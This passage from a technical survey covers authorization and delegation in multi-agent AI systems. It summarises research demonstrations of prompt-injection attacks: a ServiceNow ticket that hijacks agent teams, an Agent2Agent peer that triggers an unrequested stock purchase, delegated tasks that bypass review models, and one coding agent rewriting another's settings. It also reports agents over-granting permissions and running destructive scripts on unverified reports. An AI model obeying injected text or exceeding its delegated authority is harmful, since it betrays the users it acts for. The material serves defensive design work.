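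The entry for "B for A" can be narrower or wider than the one for A, and Abadi and colleagues give an example of each. A file server might refuse a workstation known to be malicious, even if the user logged in on it is allowed to read the files. It might also let a trusted machine read programs that the user is allowed to run but not read, because the machine will run them without showing them to the user. The second case breaks the narrowing rule because the delegate gets a permission that its delegator lacks.

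Abadi and colleagues also call A ∧ B a meet, which is easy to confuse with the meet in Muruaga's formula. Their A ∧ B is a joint principal, which is at least as powerful as either member because it has both signatures, whereas Muruaga's meet combines limits, so the result is at most as powerful as either scope.

The calculus also covers one person with two active roles:

A as (R ∧ R′) = (A as R) ∧ (A as R′)

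Someone acting in both roles can do whatever either role allows, as under the union rule, and also anything that requires both. That suits a trusted person but, as with skills, it assumes that nobody else can influence how the combined permissions are used.

### Six forms of delegation

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, treat delegation as a contract whose terms the system checks each time an agent acts. They distinguish six forms:

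| Form | What the delegate may do | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the delegator may do | The agent can do whatever the clerk can |
| Scoped | A subset of actions or resources | The agent can read supplier payments |
| Conditional | Act only while a condition holds | The agent can read mail only from the company network |
| Depth-bounded | Pass the task on at most K times | With K = 0, the agent can't use sub-agents |
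| Temporal | Act only during a set period | The agent has access for one hour |
| Group | Act only if several people authorize it | Two of three managers must agree |

One delegation can combine several of these. The clerk might let the agent read Acme's payments for an hour and pass the task on once.

The system stores users, agents and delegations as a graph, and adds agents to a company's existing rules without changing what people may do. For viewing a folder, the result is:

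viewers = people already allowed ∪ (agents in scope ∩ agents delegated by those people)

An agent is "in scope" for a folder if it has an active session in the part of the organization the folder belongs to. In Ibrahim and Li's example, Bob delegates to an agent for an hour, and the agent has a session in the engineering department. The agent can view an engineering folder that Bob can view until the hour ends or someone removes the session from the department. When the hour ends, any sub-agent linked to Bob only through that agent also loses access.

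Ibrahim and Li say that delegations should narrow along the chain, but their basic formula checks only the two ends. To view the folder, a sub-agent needs a path of delegations from someone who can view it, and its own session in the right department. The formula doesn't check whether the agent in the middle could view the folder. A company that wants Muruaga's rule has to add the limits at each hop.

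Group delegation needs a trusted program because the basic formulas can't count approvals. The program must confirm that two of the three managers agreed before it adds the delegation to the graph.

### Tokens that carry the limits

If all the agents run on one host, the host can keep their scopes in its own records. *Delegation as Data* (2026) describes a demonstration that uses the agent program OpenClaw and Cedar, a language for access policies. Each delegation is data used in evaluating the policies, so an agent can give a sub-agent narrower permissions without anyone rewriting the policies.

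When a chain crosses several services, a token usually has to carry the limits. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, let anyone who holds a token add restrictions without contacting the service that issued it:

1. The service creates a token with an identifier and signs it using a secret key K: s₀ = H(K, identifier). H is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
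2. The office agent adds a restriction, such as "Acme's payments only", and uses the old signature to compute a new one: s₁ = H(s₀, restriction).
3. It passes on the restricted token with s₁ and keeps s₀ to itself.
4. When a sub-agent uses the token, the service recomputes the signatures from K and checks that every restriction holds.

The sub-agent can add further restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove the first one because it can't compute s₀ from s₁. The service must be able to interpret each restriction to enforce it. The restrictions must also be chosen well. If the office agent's model chooses them, malicious instructions in a bill could cause it to pass on the token unrestricted, though the sub-agent would still have no more permissions than the office agent.

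OAuth, the standard behind MCP's tokens, takes a different approach in which an authorization server trades one token for another. Jones (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguishes impersonation, where the service can't tell the agent from the user, from delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity and the token can name both. For the lookup helper, a delegation token might contain:

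- user: the clerk
- current actor: the payment lookup
- earlier actors: the bill checker, then the office agent
- scope: read the ledger

The same standard, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, requires a service to consider only the current actor and the token's main contents when it decides on access. The earlier actors are "informational only", so they serve as a history and do not limit access.

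This matters if the authorization server issues too broad a token. Suppose it gives the lookup helper a token for sending mail, because the clerk may send mail and the helper's role includes it. The token also names the bill checker, which had no permission to send mail, but the mail service has to ignore that name, so it accepts the request. The record would help an investigator afterwards.

Ignoring earlier actors is reasonable if the server narrows the scope at every exchange, because the final scope then already reflects every earlier limit. The server has to check that:

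new scope ⊆ scope of the token it replaces

Under the standard, a new token might be narrower, but each deployment sets its own policy. The standard also doesn't tie the tokens closely together, so canceling the clerk's original token may not cancel the helper's. A request that lists two scopes and two services counts as a request for both scopes at both services, which can be more than the task needs.

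*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to preserve and validate the record of actors. The draft would make it harder to falsify who took part, but a genuine list of names doesn't show what each agent was allowed to do.

### What sub-agents inherit in Claude Code

Claude Code follows the narrowing rule for most tools but not for permission modes. As Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains, a sub-agent without a tool list inherits the main conversation's tools, minus a few that Claude Code withholds from sub-agents. A developer can then remove tools with `disallowedTools` and limit the rest with `tools`. If P is the inherited pool, D the denied list and T the allowed list, the sub-agent gets:

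(P − D) ∩ T

The denied list can only block whole tools. If a developer uses it to block one shell command, the sub-agent loses the entire shell. To block only that command, the developer can give the sub-agent a hook, a script that checks each shell command before it runs. A deny rule in the settings also works, but it applies to the main conversation as well.

Like the `mcpServers` field, the persistent memory option adds tools to a sub-agent. The sub-agent automatically gets the tools for reading, writing and editing files so it can manage its notes. A developer who wants a read-only reviewer should therefore be careful about giving it persistent memory.

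The permission mode determines which calls need the user's approval. A sub-agent inherits the main conversation's mode unless its developer sets another, and Claude Code sometimes ignores that setting. In the table, `acceptEdits` approves file edits automatically, and `plan` allows only read-only exploration:

| Main conversation's mode | Sub-agent's setting | Mode it runs in | Mode under a narrowing rule |
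|---|---|---|---|
| `bypassPermissions` | `default` | `bypassPermissions` | `default` |
| `acceptEdits` | `plan` | `acceptEdits` | `plan` |
| `default` | `acceptEdits` | `acceptEdits` | `default` |
| `default` | `bypassPermissions` | `default` | `default` |
| `plan` | `acceptEdits` | `plan` | `plan` |

In the first two rows, the developer wanted a stricter sub-agent and didn't get one. In the third, the sub-agent can edit files without asking, although the main conversation can't. Anthropic warns that sub-agents may be less constrained in their behavior than the main agent, and inheriting `bypassPermissions` gives them full system access without prompts. Tool lists and deny rules are safer for limits that must hold, because they don't depend on the mode.

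Claude Code also limits how far delegation can spread. By default, sub-agents can nest three layers deep, and Claude can't start another while 20 are running. A session has no limit on the total number of sub-agents. A developer can cap the number of turns a sub-agent takes, but none of these limits corresponds to Muruaga's ceiling on cumulative damage.

Claude Code gives developers only partial control over which sub-agents can start which others. An agent that runs as the main session can have a list of the types it may start, but Claude Code ignores such a list in a sub-agent's definition, so the sub-agent can start other types too. To prevent this, a developer can withhold the tool for starting sub-agents or use deny rules to block particular types for the whole session.

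### Approvals relayed by another agent

Permissions narrow as they pass down the chain, but a sub-agent reports back to an agent that can do more. Suppose the bill checker reports that the clerk has approved a payment to a new account. The bill checker may have copied that sentence from the bill. In the terms of Abadi and colleagues, the bill checker is quoting the clerk, which proves only that the bill checker made the claim.

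Claude Code delivers each sub-agent's report under a header stating that any approvals claimed in it are the sub-agent's words and carry no authority from the user. It also scans the report for text that imitates Claude Code's own messages and alters that text so that it reads as ordinary text. If the report mentions certain permission settings, the scan adds a warning. Anthropic says the scan doesn't judge whether text is malicious.

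The header is only text, so the main model could still treat the claim as true. Any resulting tool call has to pass the usual permission checks, but those don't help if the user has already allowed the tool to run without confirmation.

Training can make a model more cautious, but a host shouldn't rely on the model to recognize a false approval. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from its models, and acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to these ideals.

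The host can get approvals from the user directly instead of relaying them through a model. When a background sub-agent in Claude Code needs permission, a prompt with the sub-agent's name appears in the user's main session, and the user's answer goes to Claude Code. But if the user allows a tool for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies that permission to the main conversation too. The agent that started the sub-agent can then use the tool, even if the user meant to allow it only for the sub-agent.

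Muruaga's approval tokens are stricter. When an action's estimated impact exceeds a threshold, the host requires a token that is valid only for that exact action, resource, inputs and session. The token expires and works only once. If the clerk approves a payment of $500 to Acme, an agent can't use the token to pay someone else or to pay Acme twice. The token can pass through any number of agents because none of them can change what the clerk approved.

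### When a specialist needs more than its caller

The main objection to narrowing is that people often delegate a task because they can't do it themselves. Suppose the clerk needs the warehouse's total wage cost for a budget but isn't allowed to see individual salaries. A payroll agent could add them up, but under the narrowing rule it can't read them either, because the clerk can't.

A similar problem arises even when the user has every permission. If the bill checker needs read_mail and another sub-agent needs send_mail, the office agent above them must have both, so the agent that only coordinates the work ends up with the most dangerous combination of tools. One solution is to separate the right to pass on a permission from the right to use it. The host would let the office agent assign send_mail to a sub-agent but reject the office agent's own calls to that tool. However, the office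 agent would still have the authority to send mail, since it can tell the sub-agent what to write.

In the payroll case, the company can provide a narrow service instead of a delegate with wider permissions. The service has its own permission to read salaries and offers one operation, such as `department_total`. The clerk's agents can call that operation and pass this permission down the chain, either whole or narrowed to one department, but they never get permission to read salaries. The narrowing rule still holds for everything the clerk delegates, because the company gave the service its permission to read salaries directly.

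This is the same idea as the trusted machine that runs programs its users may not read. It works only if the service's answers don't reveal individual salaries. If a department has one employee, the total is that person's salary. If someone joins a department, the difference between the totals before and after reveals what the new employee earns. The service therefore has to refuse requests about very small departments and guard against comparisons. Its developers have to anticipate such requests, because a mistake would make the service a confused deputy.

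The reply is also much weaker if the service is an AI agent that accepts requests in ordinary language. In Anthropic's example of `mcpServers`, a sub-agent for testing websites has browser tools that the main conversation lacks. The main agent can't call those tools, but it can request any browser action from the sub-agent, and a hostile web page or email that the main agent has read can influence the request. By contrast, `department_total` accepts only the name of a department, so a hostile bill could at most make it report the wrong department's total.

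## How chains of agents gain privileges they were not given

Unlike the payroll service, most agents accept any text, including text from other agents, so a chain of them can do things that nobody meant to permit. There are four main routes:

- A weaker agent gets a stronger one to act for it.
- An agent treats another agent's reply as an instruction.
- One agent edits another's settings.
- A credential keeps working after its task has ended.

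The main cases below are researchers' demonstrations, and none of the reports describes harm to real users. *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of continuously running agents, notes that there is little evidence about which failures occur in practice.

### A stronger agent obeys a weaker one

ServiceNow is a platform that companies use for support tickets and similar records. Its Now Assist agents can recruit one another for work they can't do alone. AppOmni, a security company, exploited this in a test that The Hacker News (2025) reported in November 2025:

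1. A user with few permissions created a ticket and put instructions for agents in its description. The user couldn't read other people's tickets.
2. An administrator had an agent that categorizes tickets process it.
3. The instructions led that agent to recruit a record-management agent, which can read and change records.
4. The record-management agent copied a confidential ticket's contents into the user's own ticket.

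Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the interaction, so the administrator's permissions applied to every step. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to make a user an administrator and to email data out of the company.

The narrowing rule was absent. Going by AppOmni's description of the two agents, it would have changed the result:

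| | Read tickets | Change tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator | yes | yes |
| Categorizing agent | yes | no |
| Record-management agent | yes | yes |
| What ServiceNow allowed | yes | yes |
| What the narrowing rule would allow | yes | no |

The record-management agent could still have read the confidential ticket but couldn't have copied it anywhere. The narrowing rule would also defeat much of the purpose of recruiting agents.

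AppOmni recommends dividing agents into small teams, each with a single task, and requiring a person's approval for powerful tools. By default, ServiceNow puts agents that share a channel in the same team and lets them find each other. ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended this behavior, and updated its documentation. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, but customers can follow most of its advice without buying anything.

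*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a variant in which an agent that lacks permission for an action configures and launches a more privileged agent to take it. The narrowing rule would prevent this too.

### A reply that acts as an instruction

Hostile text can also come back up the chain. In October 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated this with the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that lets agents from different organizations work together.

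In two demonstrations, a user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market. The assistant passed the request to a research assistant, which was malicious for the test and sent extra messages before returning the news. In one demonstration, a series of harmless-looking questions led the financial assistant to reveal its conversation with the user, its instructions and its list of tools. In the other, the messages led it to buy 10 shares the user hadn't asked for. A typical chat window would have shown the user only the news.

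The research assistant never gained permission to trade. The financial assistant used its own permission in the user's session, so intersecting the user's entitlements with the agent's scope wouldn't have blocked the purchase. The system lacked history-based control, which in Abadi and Fournet's version would have removed the financial assistant's buying tool as soon as it received a message from an agent that wasn't allowed to trade. The Android defense by Felt and colleagues wouldn't have helped, because it lets an app keep its permissions when it receives a reply to its own request.

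Unit 42 hadn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, and says it doesn't reveal a flaw in the protocol itself. Its main advice is to have the user confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model can't influence, such as a push notification.

### Experiments on hijacked teams of agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how often this route worked in three open-source systems. In a typical setup, one agent reads files or web pages, another runs code, and an orchestrator decides which agent acts next. The researchers planted text that imitated an operational message, such as an error report. The reading agent passed it to the orchestrator, which treated it as a true account of what the task required.

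The table shows how often the system ran the attacker's code after visiting a hostile web page. AutoGen has three rows because the researchers tested three of its methods for choosing the next agent.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
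| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

Triedman and colleagues found that GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user asked for it outright, yet systems built on GPT-4o ran an attacker's code most of the time. Earlier prompt-injection methods worked in at most 1% of runs. In some runs, one agent refused and the others found a way to run the code anyway. The researchers tested these systems only in a lab, and the models are now several generations old.

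Each system had the union of its agents' permissions, and nothing limited which of those permissions a web page could cause the system to use. A rule against running code after reading an untrusted page would have stopped the attack, but it would also have blocked many ordinary programming tasks.

Current coding agents have a related weakness. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 13 harmful goals, such as stealing a credential or deleting a database. With three older attack methods, hostile text in a project file achieved none of the goals in Claude Code or Codex. When the text instead led the main agent to hand the task to a sub-agent, the attack achieved all 13 goals in all six products.

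The boundary failed because the host presents a delegated task to the sub-agent as a message from the user. Instructions from a stranger's file therefore reach the sub-agent as if the user had typed them. In the notation of Abadi and colleagues, such a message is at most an agent quoting the user, rather than the user's own request.

Three of the products can have a second model review risky actions, but the researchers still achieved every goal with this review turned on. In one case, the reviewer rated an action high-risk but approved it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action".

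These totals count a goal as achieved if any of up to 10 attempts worked. Without the reviewer, the success rate per attempt ranged from 32% in Claude Code to 100% in Codex. He et al. also adapted their attack to Claude Code, so the comparison with older methods probably overstates the effect of delegation. A more direct comparison still suggests that delegation has an effect. GPT-5.5 refused to start a server with an obvious backdoor when the request came from a file, but a sub-agent running the same model started it when the request arrived as a delegated task.

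Success rates vary with the system and the attack. In the six-agent system tested in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks that misdirected the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time.

A sub-agent can also mislead a stronger model without giving it any instructions. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records among genuine files and asked Claude Code 180 factual questions. With one set of forgeries, Claude Opus 5 gave the forged answer once when it read the files itself. It gave the forged answer 75 times when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 read them and reported back, and never when the sub-agent was another Opus 5. Opus had noticed the forgery's missing provenance in all 180 runs, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96.

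Failures also occur without delegation. When Codex's main model read the files itself, another kind of forgery fooled it in 172 of 180 cases. Explicit instructions to agents failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them. Adding a check given only a warning that the files might be unreliable cut failures from 15 in 40 to one in 40.

This experiment concerned false information rather than permissions, but false information can lead an agent to misuse permissions it already has. An office agent that accepts a false account number from its bill checker can pay the wrong person without any new permission. Labels can make false reports more persuasive. In one run in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), an orchestrator gave a disk-cleaning skill to a sub-agent that the system displayed as a top model, though it ran a weaker one. The sub-agent ran the skill's destructive script and reported success,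 and the orchestrator accepted the report without checking.

### One agent edits another's settings

Many developers use two coding agents on the same project, and one agent can remove the other's limits. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed this in September 2025 in Embrace The Red's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*. In his example, hostile text hijacks GitHub Copilot, which then writes to Claude Code's configuration files, where it can add a malicious tool server or allow new shell commands. When the developer next opens Claude Code, it loads the changed settings and can run the attacker's code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings in the same way.

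Here the attacker bypasses prohibitions and ceilings by editing the files that contain them. Claude Code still combines its rules in the right order, but they are no longer the rules the developer chose. Copilot has permission only to write a file, but if that file determines what Claude Code may do, Copilot's authority includes everything Claude Code can be set up to do.

Willison explained at the time that well-designed agents already couldn't change their own settings freely, but running several agents let one change another's settings, because each product protected only its own files. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, independently tried the same technique in March 2026 and found that it still worked.

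Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which didn't consider it severe enough to fix immediately. He recommends that agents ask before writing to any hidden configuration file or folder. A sandbox that makes every agent's settings read-only would be more reliable, because a vendor can't keep track of where every other product stores its rules.

### A credential outlives its task

Suppose the office agent gives a sub-agent a credential to look up one payment, and the credential still works the next day. Anyone with a copy could use it, even though the sub-agent has finished. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reproduced this failure in a test program modeled on common practice. The main agent received one broad credential and passed it unchanged to its sub-agents and tools. An attacker who stole the credential could use it from elsewhere.

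The permission kept its full scope through each delegation and remained valid after the task ended. A narrower credential would have limited the damage, but only an expiry time or a link to one particular program would have made the stolen copy useless. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that revoking a permission partway through a long task has to interrupt the agents already at work, so checking permissions only at the start isn't enough.

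Instructions can also remain in effect after the task they came from has ended. He and colleagues got agents to save hostile text as a scheduled task or a long-term goal. The host later delivered the text as a message from the user, and the researchers achieved all 13 of their goals in each of the four combinations of product and feature they tested. A host could avoid this by storing each task's source with its text and checking that source's current permissions when the task runs.

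Attackers don't even need a stolen credential to use many real services. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live MCP servers, in which over 40% offered tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth servers tested had at least one authentication flaw. The survey doesn't show how many attackers have exploited these weaknesses.

### The tests in *Delegation Without Trust*

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker controls everything every model writes, while the software that issues credentials and checks tool calls works correctly. A system passes their test only if a hijacked agent still can't exceed what someone delegated to it. They consider four threats:

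- An agent uses a permission it legitimately has for the attacker's purpose.
- An attacker steals a credential and uses it elsewhere.
- Injected text makes an agent go beyond its task.
- An attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more permission than its task needs.

From these they derive eight requirements. They then ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight, although none of them claims to be an authorization system. The table gives the ratings for MCP and the number of existing standards, out of nine, that fully meet each requirement:

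| Requirement | MCP | Standards that fully meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each agent's permission to a person | partly | 3 |
| Narrow permission at each delegation | no | 2 |
| Tie a credential to the program that received it | partly | 3 |
| Keep credentials short-lived | yes | 5 |
| Replace keys automatically | partly | 1 |
| Revoke permission promptly | partly | 0 |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | no | 0 |
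| Make decisions outside the model | partly | 3 |

Dantuluri and Sundi conclude that the necessary parts exist but nobody has combined them for chains of agents. But by their own ratings, none of the nine standards fully provides prompt revocation or a complete log, so combining them would still leave gaps. The ratings are also matters of judgment. MCP's ratings for key replacement, revocation and logging differ in a second table in the same paper.

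To close the gaps, they wrote a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. Each time one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that carries narrower permissions than the last and works only for the agent that receives it. The broker checks every tool call against the token without consulting a model.

The broker blocked all four threats in the test scenarios, resisted 11 attacks on its own design, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked sub-agent could perform all of them with a shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

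The program worked as intended in these tests, but the results are little evidence of how useful the broker is in practice. The sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions because its simulated task needed that many. Nobody has tested the broker with a live model or inside LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen. Dantuluri and Sundi also work for a company that sells a related product.

The claim to block confused deputies also needs a qualification, because a hijacked agent can still misuse the permissions that its grant includes.

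### Whether an algorithm can find every leak

A company might want to know in advance whether any sequence of delegations could give an agent a particular permission. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every possible system.

Their model is a table with a row for each subject (such as a running program), a column for each object (such as a file), and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example:

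if *owner* has "own" for *file*, add "read" for *friend* to *file*

The safety question is whether a right can ever appear in a cell that didn't already contain it. This is easy to answer for some systems, such as an example that Tripunitara and Li give in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Alice owns a file, and nobody has the right to read anything. The only command that grants "read" requires someone to have it already, so "read" can never appear, however many subjects and files Alice creates. "Own" can appear in new cells, because anyone who creates a file becomes its owner.

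No algorithm can answer the general question, because the commands can imitate any computer program. The table acts as the program's memory, and creating subjects adds more memory. Someone can write the commands so that a right leaks exactly when the program stops. An algorithm that could predict every leak could therefore predict whether any program will ever stop, which no algorithm can do. Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper, but neither affects this result. They also proved that the question is undecidable under several other definitions of a leak.

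More restricted systems can be easy to check. In the take-grant model, a subject with the "take" right over another can acquire that subject's rights, and a subject with the "grant" right over another can share its own rights with that subject. The rules are fixed, so a checker only has to look for certain paths in a graph of who has which right over whom. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder showed in 1976 that this check takes time proportional to the size of the system.

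The undecidability result doesn't apply to a fixed set of agents. With four agents, 10 resources and five rights, the table has 4 × 10 × 5 = 200 possible entries. Each is either present or absent, so there are 2²⁰⁰ possible tables, which is far too many to examine one by one but still finite, so the question can always be answered in principle. If the commands only add rights, a checker can apply them until nothing changes, which takes at most 200 additions.

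Agents that can start other agents without limit are closer to the general case, but the narrowing rule still keeps them safe if nothing else adds permissions. Harrison and colleagues point out that, despite their theorem, it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe. But the theorem does mean that no vendor can offer a checker that works for all the delegation rules its customers might write.

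The same trade-off applies to rules about sequences of tool calls. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that if a policy language has two counters that can go up and down, no algorithm can always determine whether a policy ever forbids anything. A more restricted language avoids the problem and can still express rules such as "send nothing after the permission is revoked".

Any such check covers only the rights in the table. In AppOmni's main test, the ticket's author gained no new rights, so a checker would have reported no leak. But Harrison and colleagues show how to represent indirect access, in which one subject reads a file through another that has permission. A company could add an indirect right wherever one person's text reaches an agent that works for someone else. The table would then show that the ticket's author could read whatever the administrator's agents could.

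## How accurately agents choose the permissions a task needs

A leak checker doesn't test whether the permissions in its table are the right ones, and neither does any rule for combining them. If the lists are wrong, the union keeps every unneeded tool that appears on any list, and the intersection drops every needed tool that is missing from even one. Omissions also build up along a delegation chain. If each agent's list omits a random 10% of the needed permissions, only about 73% (0.9³) remain after three hops.

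### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed. Recall is the share of needed permissions that the agent received. If G is the set of granted permissions and N the set the task needs:

- precision = |G ∩ N| / |G|
- recall = |G ∩ N| / |N|

Suppose the office agent has to check a bill and tell the supplier when to expect payment. It needs read_mail, read_ledger and send_mail, three of the host's 10 tools.

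| Grant | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| read_ledger | 1/1 = 100% | 1/3 = 33% |
| read_mail, read_ledger, change_bank_details, delete_file | 2/4 = 50% | 2/3 = 67% |
| All 10 tools | 3/10 = 30% | 3/3 = 100% |

Precision and recall need to be read together, since granting every permission always gives perfect recall. When precision is low, the agent holds permissions it doesn't need and could misuse if hijacked. Low recall leaves it without permissions it does need, so it has to stop or ask for more. Both measures count all permissions equally, although an unneeded change_bank_details permission is far more dangerous than an unneeded calendar permission.

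A task may also have more than one smallest sufficient grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. For example, a program can read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's database service, with either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations, including some that change data, while the other is read-only but covers 565. Neither contains the other, so which is safer depends on which risks concern the company most. About 30% to 33% of the tasks for Microsoft's service and 3.2% of those for Google's had more than one smallest sufficient grant. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so the rates for real requests may differ.

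It is also hard to find out which permissions a task needed, because an agent may use one it could have done without. *Aletheia* (2026) tests each permission declared in a coding agent's rule file by rerunning the task without it, which takes n + 1 runs for n permissions. If the task still succeeds, the removed permission was unnecessary in that setup. But two permissions may each be unnecessary only because the other is there, and a failed run doesn't prove that the agent needed the removed permission.

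### Choosing skills and tools

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose the narrowest skill or tool that will do the job. The benchmark covers email, online shopping and file management, with 20 skills and 56 to 62 tools in each area. Every skill and tool has one of five privilege levels, from observing to bulk or administrative control, but the models don't see these levels.

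In the first test, ten models each chose a skill for 600 requests. They chose one that was too powerful, or gave no usable answer, for 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 52.7% (GPT-5.4) of requests. Failure rates were 3.3% to 16.7% when the request's wording made the required access fairly clear, and 75.3% to 87.3% when it hinted at a broader scope than the job required.

In the second test, the models received the right skill, with its full instructions and limits, and chose tools for 1,543 requests. The table shows five of the ten models. The column for incomplete answers is calculated from the others.

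| Model | Exactly right | Included a tool outside the reference set | Incomplete | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26.1% | 47.2% | 26.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 25.9% | 45.0% | 28.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 22.7% | 47.8% | 28.1% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.4% | 47.9% | 17.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.2% | 43.8% | 18.2% | 22.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models almost never fail by being too cautious, but their failure rate does not count incomplete answers. Across the ten models, 17% to 29% of answers omitted a needed tool without adding an unneeded one, so low recall is a substantial problem in this test too.

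The benchmark probably overstates how often agents take more privilege than they need in ordinary use. Its broader options were deliberately designed to be more convenient, and its prompts included no instruction to use the least privilege. The second test also counts any tool outside the reference set as over-privileged, even a weak one. Xu found that six frontier models picked a minimal grant in 99% of 1,708 decisions when every option was already known to be sufficient. Models seem to be much better at comparing sufficient grants than at working out which tools are sufficient.

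Even so, the second test is good evidence against relying on a skill's written limits. The models were given those limits and still chose tools outside them, so Li and colleagues recommend enforcing limits outside the model. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents often pick a more powerful tool than they need, and that general safety training doesn't solve this problem. Further training aimed at the problem reduced it.

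### Missing and surplus permissions together

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthBench, which tests for both errors. Given a task and a terminal environment, a model lists the files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for all 120 tasks, and programs check whether the agent completes the task and whether an attack succeeds.

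Frontier models often left out permissions the job required while granting others that it never used or that exposed sensitive files, so a company can't fix their choices just by telling them to be stricter or more generous. More reasoning time didn't help, because each model just made its own kind of mistake more consistently.

Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the decision into two steps. The model works through the task in advance and lists everything it might need, then checks each entry and removes those it can't justify. On tasks involving sensitive files, this raised success by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little. It also reduced successful attacks on every model tested.

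Missing permissions can cause worse problems than an extra question to the user. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict company security rules, such as read-only files and limited network access. Blocked agents tended to keep working until they ran out of time or gave a wrong answer, when they should have stopped and reported the obstacle. The effect on performance and cost varied by model.

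### Skills that do more than the task requires

The right permissions also depend on the request, as with the skill for tracking work hours that sent a user's report to a stranger. Wu and colleagues, who found such behavior in 6,590 published skills, used a method similar to Aletheia's:

1. Their program maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts, and marks those that don't fit its stated purpose.
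2. It generates user requests that the skill could handle.
3. For each request, it checks whether the user's words permit the marked action, then reruns the skill without it to see whether the task needed it.

The program marked actions in 8,328 skills and confirmed the problem in 79% of them. It did not confirm the problem in the other 21%, which suggests that a mismatch with the skill's description isn't enough to show that an action is excessive. On 200 skills that people had labeled, the program had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 94.53%.

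Wu and colleagues then rewrote skills so that an over-privileged action runs only when the request calls for it. This cut over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and the skills still completed every legitimate task in the evaluation. The program generated the requests used in the evaluation, so an unusual request from a real user could still trigger an excessive action or fail to trigger a necessary one.

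### What managers grant to sub-agents

An agent that delegates has to choose permissions for other agents. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as managers in 41 workplace scenarios with 258 rounds of questions. The manager could read only text and only some of the files, so it had to create sub-agents and choose their tools and files. Every manager used the same sub-agent models.

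Xiong and colleagues measured the share of granted tools that each sub-agent used, and the share of granted files that it opened:

| Manager | Tool precision | File precision | Rounds completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 76.4% | 49.2% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 67.4% | 44.4% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.9% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72.5% | 40.7% | 60.9% |
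| GLM-4.7-Flash | 22.4% | 11.7% | 34.5% |

No manager reached 50% when choosing which files sub-agents could access. The managers did much better at simple distinctions. At least 92% of the time, all but GLM-4.7-Flash followed the rule against giving read-only sub-agents a tool that changes files. Sub-agents never opened many of the files they were given, so the extra access didn't seem to help with the work.

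These figures count the files a sub-agent opened, whether or not it needed them, so a manager looks precise if its sub-agent opens every file it receives. The benchmark doesn't measure recall, although a missing file can lower the completion rate. Under the 11 stronger managers, a sub-agent tried to open forbidden files an average of 0.48 to 5.78 times, depending on the manager. Some of those attempts may have been for files the sub-agent needed, and others for files outside its task.

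### Training a model to grant less

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a way to train managers to choose more precisely. Ordinary training examples show which files a sub-agent opened, but not which ones it needed. A skill's instructions often do say what each step requires, so the researchers used skills to create better examples:

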